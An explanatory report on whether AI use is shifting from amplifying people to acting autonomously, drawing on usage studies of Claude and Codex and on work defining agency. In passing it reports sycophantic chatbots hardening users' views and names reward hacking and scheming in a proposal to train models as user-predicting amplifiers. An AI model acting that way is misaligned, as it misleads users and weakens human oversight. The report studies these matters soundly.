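# How AI use could shift from amplifying people to acting autonomously

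## What separates an amplifier from an agent

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, most people have encountered them as chatbots. A person types a question or request, the model returns text, and the person decides what to do with it. Developers have also connected these models to tools, which are functions a model can call to search the web, run code, edit files, send messages or make payments. With tools, a model can finish a task itself instead of only helping a person finish it. Some products now let a model work for hours at a time, and some let it start without a new request.

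Whether AI use as a whole is shifting from amplifying people to acting autonomously depends partly on the models and partly on how people deploy them. Deployment here means everything about how people use a model apart from its trained weights (the numbers that training sets), including the product, its default settings, its permissions and tools, and the users themselves. The usual word for AI that acts autonomously, "agent", covers several things that can change separately, so distinguishing the role of models from that of deployment requires more precise terms.

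### Amplifiers, assistants and agents

An amplifier is an AI system in a role where a person starts, directs and carries out the activity and the AI makes that person's effort faster or stronger. Autocomplete is the clearest example. An assistant is an AI system that deals with its user as a helpful, person-like partner, as most chatbots do. It can serve as an amplifier, for example by commenting on a draft, or it can do the whole job. Delegation means handing over a whole task rather than asking for advice or a draft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a similar line when it sorts conversations into augmentation, where the user works back and forth with the AI, and automation, where the AI completes the task with little input. It sorts them using usage records, which are data that a product logs about how people use it. An automated classifier usually labels these records so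 that no person reads the content.

"Agent" is harder to define. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no standard definition. OpenAI says agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which stresses the result, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process and tool use. This confusion also affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants held back from sending a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go after receiving it.

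Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of real use, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition is thin, but researchers can check logs for tools, which they can't do for intentions. An agent can still serve as an amplifier, because the definition depends on a system's tools rather than its role. For example, a programmer who approves every edit a coding agent makes is using it in something close to an amplifier's role.

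### Four properties under one word

Initiative is about what starts a piece of work, whether a person's request, a schedule, an event or the system itself. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) similarly sorts triggers into user requests, external events and the system's own reviews, and it distinguishes them from how far the system then goes. The system may only prepare material, or it may suggest something for review or act without further confirmation.

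Autonomy is how much a system decides and does before a person approves, corrects or stops it. A system's action space is everything it can change in the world, as determined by its tools and permissions. For example, ChatGPT cannot open a user's Google Drive until the user gives it a tool that can access it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also includes the systems an agent can communicate with in its action space, which matters once agents interact.

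The fourth property is the complexity of the goals a system can pursue. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades it from zero to five. Near the bottom of the scale, a system pursues one goal fairly directly. Further up, it breaks a goal into subgoals that it has to balance and put in order, and at the top it generates its own goals and interprets vague ones. The paper suggests a rough measure of this complexity, the length of the plan a task needs compared with what the task would take a person. This is close to the time horizon, a common measure of AI progress, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

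*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) attributes a system's autonomy to its configuration, its action space to its tools, and its goal complexity to the underlying model and memory. If that is right, a better model directly raises goal complexity, while autonomy and action space change only when someone decides to deploy the system differently. The model's trained habits also affect autonomy, though, since Anthropic found that Claude often stops on its own to ask a question.

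Real systems often score high on one property and low on another. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that sets itself in motion to check for dust and switches itself on and off. It has plenty of initiative but very little of the other properties. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a program that has high autonomy but a tiny action space, because it runs all day unsupervised in the background but can only call a calculator. The paper contrasts this program with an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

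Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled four systems, scoring each dimension from zero to five. Their "efficacy" score combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, and "generality" is the range of tasks it can handle.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
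| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two researchers graded the systems by judgement, not measurement, and the language models they graded are old. But the table makes it hard to rank the four systems from least to most "agentic". AlphaGo has as much autonomy as Claude but can't affect anything outside a game, and the Waymo car has the most autonomy of the four but can only drive.

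Treating initiative and autonomy as one property leads to disagreements about how to classify AI tools. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) gives GitHub Copilot, a coding helper, as an example of an agentic system because it monitors the programmer's work and generates code as the work changes. Feng and colleagues put "copilot" products at the lowest of their levels of autonomy. Both descriptions fit, because a code-completion tool shows initiative by offering code unasked but has low autonomy in leaving the programmer to accept or reject it.

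### One unpaid invoice, handled five ways

A shop owner asks a chatbot how to word a firm but polite reminder to a customer who is late paying for an order, then writes and sends the message herself. This is amplification, though not quite neutral, because chatbots tend to agree too readily with their users (sycophancy).

Next time, she asks the chatbot to write the message. She changes a line of the draft and sends it. She has delegated only the writing. The AI's output is still just text on her screen, and it can reach the customer only if she sends it.

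Now suppose she uses an agent with access to her email and tells it to send the reminder. The model and the wording may be the same as before, but the system can now send the email itself. Unless she has told the agent to show her the message first, any wrong amount in the draft goes to the customer. When Anthropic sorted agent actions by whether they could be undone, it gave an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

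An always-on agent starts work on a schedule or when something happens, without a new request. Hers reads the accounts every morning, finds who is late, writes to them, and writes again a week later. The initiative has moved from her to the agent. She gave it one standing instruction, perhaps months ago, and may learn of a particular reminder only when an annoyed customer calls. The goal has also grown, from sending one message to keeping late payments down.

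*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes initiative from a timer by whether anything remains to be decided when the trigger fires. A thermostat's threshold settles in advance whether, when and how it acts, so its behaviour is neither commanded nor self-initiated. The same is true of a script that mails a fixed reminder on the thirtieth day. But an agent that checks the account, sees that this customer always pays in the first week of the month, and waits has made a decision. The paper counts the agent's later reminder as self-initiated because no instruction was in force at that moment, even though the reminder serves the owner's standing wish. The owner still chose the goal, which matches Chai and Railton's observation that people mostly set the goals of current systems, while the systems have freedom over sub-goals and plans.

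Finally, the customer gets an agent too. The shop's agent asks for payment, the customer's agent offers half now and half in March, the shop's agent asks for a late fee, and they settle. The goal now involves trade-offs, such as getting paid this week versus keeping a good customer, and the result depends on how the other agent adapts. The shop's agent need not become more autonomous, since the owner can insist on approving any discount. If she doesn't, neither human reads the offers as the agents exchange them. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. By that definition, an agent working for another agent can consult its "user" at every step without involving a person.

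If using tools makes software an agent, it becomes one when it first sends an email itself. For people who care more about who starts a task, the more important change comes later, when the software begins chasing debts that nobody mentioned that day. Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the other.

### From operator to observer

Scales of automation are much older than chatbots. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them through the car industry's levels of automated driving back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, which are defined by the role left to the user.

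To show that the levels do not depend on capability, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools, computer, and request the same at every level. The request is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

When the user is an operator, she does the planning, and the agent suggests search terms when she opens a browser, summarises a report when she clicks a button and completes code as she types. When she is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, she edits it and they divide the work, and she can take over any part at any time. When she is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work but asks her which literature deserves a closer look. She can comment or pause it, but she may be unable to take over. When she is an approver, the agent shows her its plan without asking for her opinion and turns to her only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off,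 for example to get a password or settle the format of the final report. When she is an observer, the agent takes her request and completes the report without her involvement, though she can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

So one model can sit at any of the five levels, and in practice permissions and defaults determine which. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch that off. Anthropic found that newer users use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. It concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how autonomously the model acts. It also describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

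The scale has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, all five versions of the example begin with a request, so the scale measures what happens after that and barely measures initiative. An invoice agent that sends a reminder when told to and one that looks for late payers unprompted could both have the owner as approver. Second, a user's actual role can differ from the assigned one. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and an approver who clicks yes to everything is effectively an observer.

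Measuring a system's level is harder than describing it. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen pass mark, a standby user becomes steadily more involved until it passes. The agent's level is set by the least involvement it needs to pass. This seems to make the level depend on capability again, because the test measures how much help an agent needs more than how much supervision it gets. A weak agent whose owner lets it run unsupervised would fail the first round and receive a lower level than the one at which it operates.

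### Training a model to be an amplifier

So far "amplifier" has described a role that people give a system, but one proposal from the AI safety field would train models to be amplifiers. Developers now train most chatbots to play an assistant, which encourages the model to treat itself as separate from the user, with its own personality and goals, one of which is supposed to be serving the user. A model trained as an amplifier would instead predict what the user would have done with more time, energy or resources. It would take in the current state of affairs and what the user wants, and output the state the user would have brought about.

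The safety argument is that such a prediction can be judged against the user's own writing. A model continuing a story, for example, is right if it writes what the user would have written after a few more hours of work. It should not deceive or reward hack (score well without doing the task) unless the user would have. Even a perfect autocomplete would not act against its user, because it would predict only what the user was about to write, and that would not include acting against themselves.

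How well this works depends on which extra resources the prediction assumes the user has. Assuming a few extra hours stays close to reality, but a model that only matches a few hours of human work will never do better than a human. With a year, the prediction is less well defined, because nobody spends a year on an email to their manager. An existing technique, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, tries to build up to that much time in small steps. It trains an AI to imitate a person who has little time but can ask the AI for help, then repeats the process until the result approximates a great many short-lived copies of the person consulting one another. If the imagined user also has money and hires people, the model has to simulate those people, including any who cheat. If the imagined resource is a tireless helper who does everything for free, the amplifier has become an ordinary assistant,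 and no fact about the world determines what that helper would do.

Reinforcement learning is a further problem because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, which trains a model to score well and hardly to predict anyone. The proposal's answer, presented as a guess, is that a model that starts out imitating a particular user should be harder to push into scheming than one that starts from the vague idea of an assistant, because people don't scheme against themselves.

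The only evidence is one small trial, in which a writer prompted Claude Opus 4 to drop its assistant persona and behave more like a base model (a model before assistant training). The writer also gave it past writing and an outline. The drafts were closer to the writer's style than usual but still needed heavy editing. A reader objected that the model might still have been an assistant imitating a base model, and suggested checks, such as whether its "random" numbers had the narrow range typical of trained chatbots.

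The safest versions of the proposal add the least to what the user could do anyway, and the useful ones become more like the assistant again. The proposal also doesn't address how the model is deployed. A model trained to predict the shop owner, with access to her email and a daily schedule, would still chase her customers unprompted. It would do so the way she would, which helps if she is patient.

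### Whether agency is in the model at all

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe models as having "more" or "less" agency. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) draws on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that people grant agency to one another, and to some things, through interaction, rather than agency being a quantity inside an individual. In the account it adopts, agency requires both flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control and shape one's behaviour and to foresee how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, and that it has rights to act and duties to answer for what it does. The paper examines six definitions from 1990s AI research and finds accountability in only one.

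They test present-day systems with everyday questions. Would a user blame the system for a failure, or would that be pointless? Can it answer for what it does, given that its explanations may have little to do with what produced its output? Would anyone give it a present and expect one back? If these questions sound absurd, they argue, the system is not yet an agent in any full sense, whatever its weights contain. They also make the political point that a company can shift blame onto its product by persuading the public that the product is an agent.

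*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a related claim from within computer science. It starts from a standard list of conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its behaviour to pursue them. It argues, philosophically and without formal proof, that an observer must make some prior choice before judging any of the four. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal, and the observer needs something beyond its behaviour to rule that goal out as trivial. The argument also applies to the invoice agent, where the observer must first choose whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model with its email access, its memory and the timer that wakes it.

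*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency depend on perspective rather than being an objective feature of a system. That is a drawback, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people measure it easily once they agree on one. Timaite and Castelle's position is harder to accommodate, because they reject measuring agency. But their objection applies much more to "agency" than to the separate properties above. For example, whether a system sent an email before anyone read it doesn't depend on whether people call that system an agent.

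The critique matters for forecasting because, if the arrangement around a model largely determines whether it acts as an agent, a trend in model capability is not enough to predict autonomous use. Liability, insurance and licensing can hold back a capable system or allow its use, as with driverless cars, for which California has both granted and revoked permission. Forecasters also have to define what they are counting. Timaite and Castelle predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". They have a good case if agents are systems that people hold to account, but they look wrong under the tool-based definition, since early in 2026 Anthropic could already study millions of interactions between people and agents. A forecast that "AI will become more agentic" would be just as hard to settle. A shop owner could, however, check her outbox to test a forecast that most of her payment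 reminders will go out without anyone having asked for them that day.

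## What records of chatbot conversations show

Calling a chatbot a "passive amplifier" implies that it waits for a person to start and steer the work, and that it strengthens what the person already wanted without changing it. Researchers can use chat records to test the first claim fairly directly. The records also provide a baseline for any shift towards autonomy, since people should be most in charge in an ordinary chat.

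The most detailed recent test is *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Stanford University group of 249,834 conversations that Anthropic drew at random from its Claude.ai chatbot between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, a Claude model answered each one for every conversation, and Anthropic gave the researchers the totals but not the conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other say in what the group published.

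### Who leads in an ordinary chat

One question was where each conversation fell on the five-level Human Agency Scale. At level 1 the AI handles the task alone, at level 2 it needs minimal human input, at level 3 the human and the AI are equal partners, at level 4 the human leads and the AI assists, and at level 5 the human is involved throughout. Level 4 accounted for 72% of conversations and levels 1 and 2 together for 18.2%, which leaves about a tenth for levels 3 and 5.

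AI-led use was common in tasks where a short brief is enough to produce a finished file. It made up 58.7% of conversations about creating slide decks, 53.3% of those about converting documents between formats, and 42.9% of those about making spreadsheets. It was rare in personal medical guidance (4.9%) and in fixing consumer hardware (4.2%). But nearly every kind of task had conversations at every level, and Shao and colleagues conclude that people decide case by case how much control to keep.

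The classifier's instructions placed a conversation at the fourth level, "Human leads", if the "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task". This criterion is looser than the label suggests, because it depends on what the AI needs rather than on who makes the decisions. Someone with a rash has to describe it before a chatbot can give useful advice, so her conversation is likely to count as human-led even if she then does exactly what the chatbot advises. Someone who knows exactly what slides she wants and describes them in one message may count as having let the AI lead.

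Other measures from the same conversations complicate the 72%. Most people gave Claude vague, high-level goals, and in 41% of conversations they asked for the whole output in one go, the lowest rating on the scale for breaking work into steps. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a habit of "autonomous delegation". But at every level of stakes, people most often reworked the output substantially. They used it unchanged in 21% of trivial, private tasks and 13% of high-stakes ones, such as contracts and regulatory filings. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the trivial tasks and 12.4 for the high-stakes ones. So a typical user seems to give loose instructions at the start and take charge afterwards by correcting the result.

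The pattern is less clear when the stakes are highest. Reworking peaked at 60% on tasks with the second-highest stakes, then dropped to 52% on high-stakes tasks, while asking for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. The paper first describes this as users scrutinising the output most closely, but its conclusion describes it as a possible weakening of human oversight. The totals don't show which interpretation is right, because users may ask for an explanation before deciding carefully or before simply accepting the output.

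In the study, 56% of the tasks people brought to the chatbot were at least "consequential", meaning that they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or carried high internal costs. That percentage excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess, so tasks at least this serious appeared in about 37% of all conversations.

The order of the tasks, with slide decks near one end and medical questions near the other, is easier to believe than exact percentages such as the 72%. To check each question, the researchers compared Claude's answers with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Agreement started at 56%, and they reworded the questions until it reached 100% on those samples, but ten conversations is a very small test. Anthropic (2026), in its account of the programme that supplied the data, also warns that some questions that worked on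 WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat has more casual and creative use.

### The chat series since 2025

Two weeks of conversations can't show a trend, but a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index can. It sorts samples of Claude use into automation and augmentation. Automation covers "directive" conversations, which have minimal back-and-forth, and "feedback loops", in which the user hands over a task but gives feedback as needed. Augmentation covers learning about a topic, working with Claude on a task over several rounds, and asking Claude to check one's own work.

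| Sample | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | not yet tracked |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | still dominant |
| February 2026 | 53% | slightly lower or level | "decreased sharply" |

In conversations sampled in August 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found more automation than augmentation for the first time. The share of directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months. The report gives three possible causes: better models, users' greater trust in them, and a change in who was using Claude.

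Three months later, much of the rise had gone. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that directive conversations had fallen back to 32% and that augmentation led again. It still saw an underlying trend towards automation, since the share remained above that of January 2025, but thought the August figure had overstated its speed. It suggested that new product features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, might have encouraged people to work with Claude over several rounds. If so, changes in deployment lowered the directive share between August and November, even though models had not got worse and growing capability would suggest a rise.

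In February 2026 augmentation in chat rose again, but only slightly. PPC Land, a trade site for marketers, puts it at 53%.

These movements are small compared with the uncertainty of the measure. Appel and colleagues classified the August conversations with an older Claude model as well as the newer one they were using. The older model labelled 45% of them as automated and the newer one 49%. That four-point difference is as large as the fall in automation between August and November. The rise in directive use still appeared with the older model, so use probably did change during 2025, but a shift of a point or two between reports means little.

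The results depend even more on what is being measured. On the Human Agency Scale, the AI led in 18.2% of Claude.ai conversations in spring 2026. By the automation measure, users had handed over the task in 45% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025. The same conversation can be classified differently on the two measures. If someone asks for an email and then for a friendlier tone, the conversation counts as automated because it is a feedback loop, but it could also count as human-led because the AI needed the person's input to get the email right. A third measure, from Anthropic, rates the AI's autonomy from one to five. On Claude.ai, this rating rose slightly from 3.38 to 3.41 between November 2025 and February 2026, while augmentation also rose.

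Chat users do not seem to delegate more as they gain experience. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were less likely to hand over a complete task (by 8.7 percentage points, according to PPC Land) and more likely to work on it with Claude over several rounds. Anthropic had guessed the opposite a year before. The comparison leaves out people who stopped using Claude, and early users may always have worked differently. In Claude Code, by contrast, experienced users switch on automatic approval more often than new users. Perhaps people who want to delegate move to a product built for it and use chat for work they want to stay involved in.

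### Why automation fell in the API data

Developers' own programs send requests to Claude through the API (application programming interface). A company might use it to sort complaints as they arrive, without anyone reading each exchange. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues classed 77% of API transcripts as automation and 12% as augmentation. Automation was the main pattern for 97% of tasks in the API, compared with 47% of those in chat. In November, Anthropic found that automated use was still dominant in the API.

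The March report states that API automation "decreased sharply" in February 2026. The main text gives neither a percentage nor a cause. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, but the main text does not mention Anthropic changing its definitions.

A change in the mix of API traffic better explains the fall in the automated share. The API sample includes data from Claude Code, which Anthropic reports had grown to a large share of it. Claude Code breaks a piece of coding work into many smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. Anthropic uses this to explain why API use had not become more concentrated in a few tasks, but it probably affects the automated share too. A programmer who reads the code and asks for changes leaves a record that looks like collaboration, while a program that sorts complaints does not. As coding sessions make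 up more of the sample, the automated share falls even if no company automates less. Splitting sessions could also cause classification errors, because a fragment may not show whether a person is steering the session or gave one instruction an hour earlier. Such errors may have contributed to the fall, but the report doesn't show how much.

Businesses do not appear to have retreated from automation. In the same period, two kinds of largely automated work at least doubled their share of API traffic. One was sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting cold emails. The other was monitoring markets and proposing trades. Anthropic also still described API work as far more likely than chat to be directive.

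The fall could occur even if automation rose overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 conversations in chat, 45% of them automated, and 100 in the API, 77% of them automated. Half of the chat conversations then move to a coding agent that uses the API, where 60% of them are automated. Chat stays at 45%, while the API share drops from 77% to about 71% because the added conversations are less automated than the existing ones. Across all 200 conversations, however, automation rises from 61% to about 65%. Anthropic does describe coding as moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated use through the API, so neither series alone can show whether use as a whole is becoming more automated.

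### Whether the amplifier is passive

In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot waits for its user, so it is fair to call it "passive" in the sense that it doesn't take the initiative. It may still influence what the user thinks.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science. They first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The team then ran preregistered experiments, in which the analysis was fixed in advance. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one were more convinced afterward that they were right and less willing to repair the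 relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Participants were randomly assigned to the chatbots, so the difference is very likely due to the sycophancy. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do, so they don't show how the quarrels ended. Still, they are evidence against the idea that chatbots are neutral amplifiers. When someone is only half convinced that she was right, the sycophantic chatbot strengthens her conviction but not her doubts.

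Experiments show that this can happen but not how often it does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and academic co-authors, looked for more serious cases in real use. It used a classifier to search about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the exchange could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. The classifier found severe potential for false beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in around one in 50 to one in 70. The rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

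These rates measure potential harm, since the classifier could rarely see whether anyone was actually harmed. Across a very large number of conversations, though, one in 1,300 is still a lot of people. Claude seldom pushed users towards a view they had not raised. Users asked it what to do, whether they were wrong or what to write to a partner, and mostly accepted the answer with little resistance. They tended to rate such conversations more favourably than others. When there were signs that users had acted on a judgement or a script from Claude, they gave worse ratings, and some expressed regret.

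Many regular users feel that AI strengthens them. Anthropic (2026) surveyed Claude users from April and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to a sample of their sessions. Of these users, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% felt it had made their skills more valuable. People with a larger share of automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect over the next year on their pay, job security and autonomy at work, but about as likely as everyone else to say they were learning more. The sample leans heavily towards regular users in computing and management, and only 12% were women, so it is weak evidence about the public. Anthropic also points out that these are self-assessments, and that people's skills can erode while they report learning.

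The survey and the studies of influence are compatible because they mostly concern different situations. A programmer who finishes more work may be right to feel more capable, while someone else gets bad support in a quarrel. Severe cases are also rare enough to barely affect an average. But the same person could feel more in control while her judgement gets worse. Cheng's participants preferred and trusted the chatbot that made them less willing to see the other side. If that is common, asking people whether AI gives them more agency will miss the cases that matter most.

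How users act in a conversation seems to make some difference. Shao and colleagues found friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in about half of conversations. When users challenged the model's reasoning in response, the classifier labeled the result productive 81.5% of the time. The challenges may not be the cause, since people probably challenge the model most on subjects they know. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she was wrong may also see nothing to challenge if it tells her she wasn't.

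### Beyond the chat window

Chat records don't show what people do after they leave the chat. If the shop owner asks for a payment reminder and closes the window, the log contains the draft but not whether she sent it, rewrote it or decided to phone the customer. Shao and colleagues note that people may edit a text after leaving Claude, in which case even less of it goes out unchanged than their figures imply. Records can also understate how much people rely on a chatbot. Someone may question an answer for ten turns, which looks like active engagement, and then follow it completely.

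Counting conversations also gives a question about last night's score the same weight as an afternoon spent on a contract. On Claude.ai, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because new and more casual users signed up. Anthropic also saw coursework fall from 19% to 12%, partly because students in several countries were on holiday. Shifts like these can change the average without anybody changing how they work. All of these records also come from one company's product, and its users and defaults may differ from those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

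The largest gap in chat records is the work that people now do with agents instead. The Stanford sample excludes Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and the study warns that its results may not apply to agents, which it describes as a large and growing share of AI use at work. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI", and it found more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for most kinds of output. If a programmer stops pasting code into a chat window and instead leaves an agent to run for an hour, the chat records show only that she asks fewer questions about code.

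## What records of agent use show

Handing a task to an agent leaves a fuller record than asking a chatbot for advice. The company running the agent can log each command and file edit, how long the agent ran, and whether the user stopped it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell agents, have published the most detailed studies of these records, and much of the work studied is programming.

### Counting people or counting tokens

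Codex is OpenAI's agent for coding and, increasingly, for office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) applied automated classifiers to records of its use up to June 2026. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, and grew fastest among non-developers. Wider access probably explains some of this. Codex began in April 2025 as a command-line tool for a limited group, and OpenAI later opened it to free accounts and released desktop apps for Mac and Windows.

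The size of the measured shift from ChatGPT to Codex depends on whether one counts people or output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes.

| Account type | Active users who used Codex | Codex share of output tokens | Codex users who never ran two agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | under 1% | 16.5% | 63.9% |
| Organizational | 17.3% | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% | 10.7% |

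The first two columns cover users of either product over 28 days, and the last covers one week in June. Among organizational accounts, fewer than one in five users had used Codex, but Codex produced most of the text.

A few heavy users can produce this result. Suppose nine engineers each get 10,000 tokens of answers from ChatGPT, while a tenth has Codex write a program, which takes 900,000 tokens. Only one engineer in ten uses Codex, but it produces 91% of the tokens. The real data for engineers outside OpenAI show the same pattern. The average engineer got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of the group's total. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

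Most people still use AI by chatting, and the count of people shows this better than the token count does. The token count is better for measuring how much of the models' output comes from agents, but it gives agents more weight. An agent writes tokens at every step of a job, including the steps that fail, while a person who asks for advice gets one answer. Neither count measures how much work people have handed over.

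The division between ChatGPT and Codex also does not match the division between amplifier and agent. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Since far more people use ChatGPT, it may well account for more tool-using turns in total, and a study that treats it as purely conversational would miss them.

### Larger tasks and parallel agents

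Johnston and colleagues studied whether people were delegating bigger jobs by using a classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need, without AI, to do each task in a sample of Codex requests. The sample covered 0.1% of individual accounts, drawn from those that let OpenAI train on their data. The share of active users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

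A user counts after a single large request, so these shares would rise even if people just sent more requests of every size. A rough calculation suggests that this is not the main reason they rose. If all users were alike and each sent about 2.8 times as many requests as before, with the same mix of sizes, the one-hour share would double from 35% to 70%, as it did. But the eight-hour share would rise only to about 6%, far below the actual 25.6%. Users are not all alike, so the calculation is only a guide, but the gap is so large that requests must have become larger, at least as measured by the classifier.

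The classifier estimates how much work a user requests, not whether Codex completed it. Someone who asks for a day's work may get back something unusable. Users also kept directing Codex after the first message. They were more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour's work in the first turn of a thread as in the fourth, which resembles the habit in chat of giving a broad instruction and then correcting the result.

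Running several agents at once differs more clearly from chatting, because nobody can follow five conversations closely. In the week studied, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more agents working at once. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never had more than one working at a time, and most of the rest peaked at two. Two turns counted as parallel if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds, which is a low threshold.

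Total running time was just as uneven. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, up 88% since early April. Among the heaviest users outside OpenAI, running time grew by about 25% in organizations and 50% on individual accounts, from much lower levels.

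Users have also started to save instructions, which OpenAI calls skills, for recurring jobs. The share of weekly Codex users who used a skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. With a skill, the user doesn't have to explain a job again, but she may still have to ask for it each time.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. This is a closer measure of autonomy than tokens. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

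The longest turns nearly doubled in length over three months while the median barely changed, so the apparent change in autonomy depends on the measure. Both measures also reflect who was using the product. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and newcomers tend to give Claude less freedom, so they may have held the median down while existing users delegated longer jobs. The longest turns later became shorter, possibly because of the newcomers or, as Anthropic suggests, because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

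People can spend half their working week with an agent and still direct it minute by minute, in short turns. In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, Anthropic reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. According to Johnston and colleagues, Anthropic also argues in the study that delegation makes subject knowledge more valuable, because someone has to supervise and check the work.

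Experienced users turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee Claude. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users supervise as thoroughly as new ones. A new user can refuse an action when Claude asks permission, and the 5% excludes those refusals. Many interruptions aren't corrections. When Anthropic sorted interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks,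 which need more human input however closely they supervise.

### Agents inside other companies' products

To look beyond Claude Code, Anthropic also sampled almost a million tool calls from its API, which other companies use to build agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending an email. Claude judged each call from its context. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

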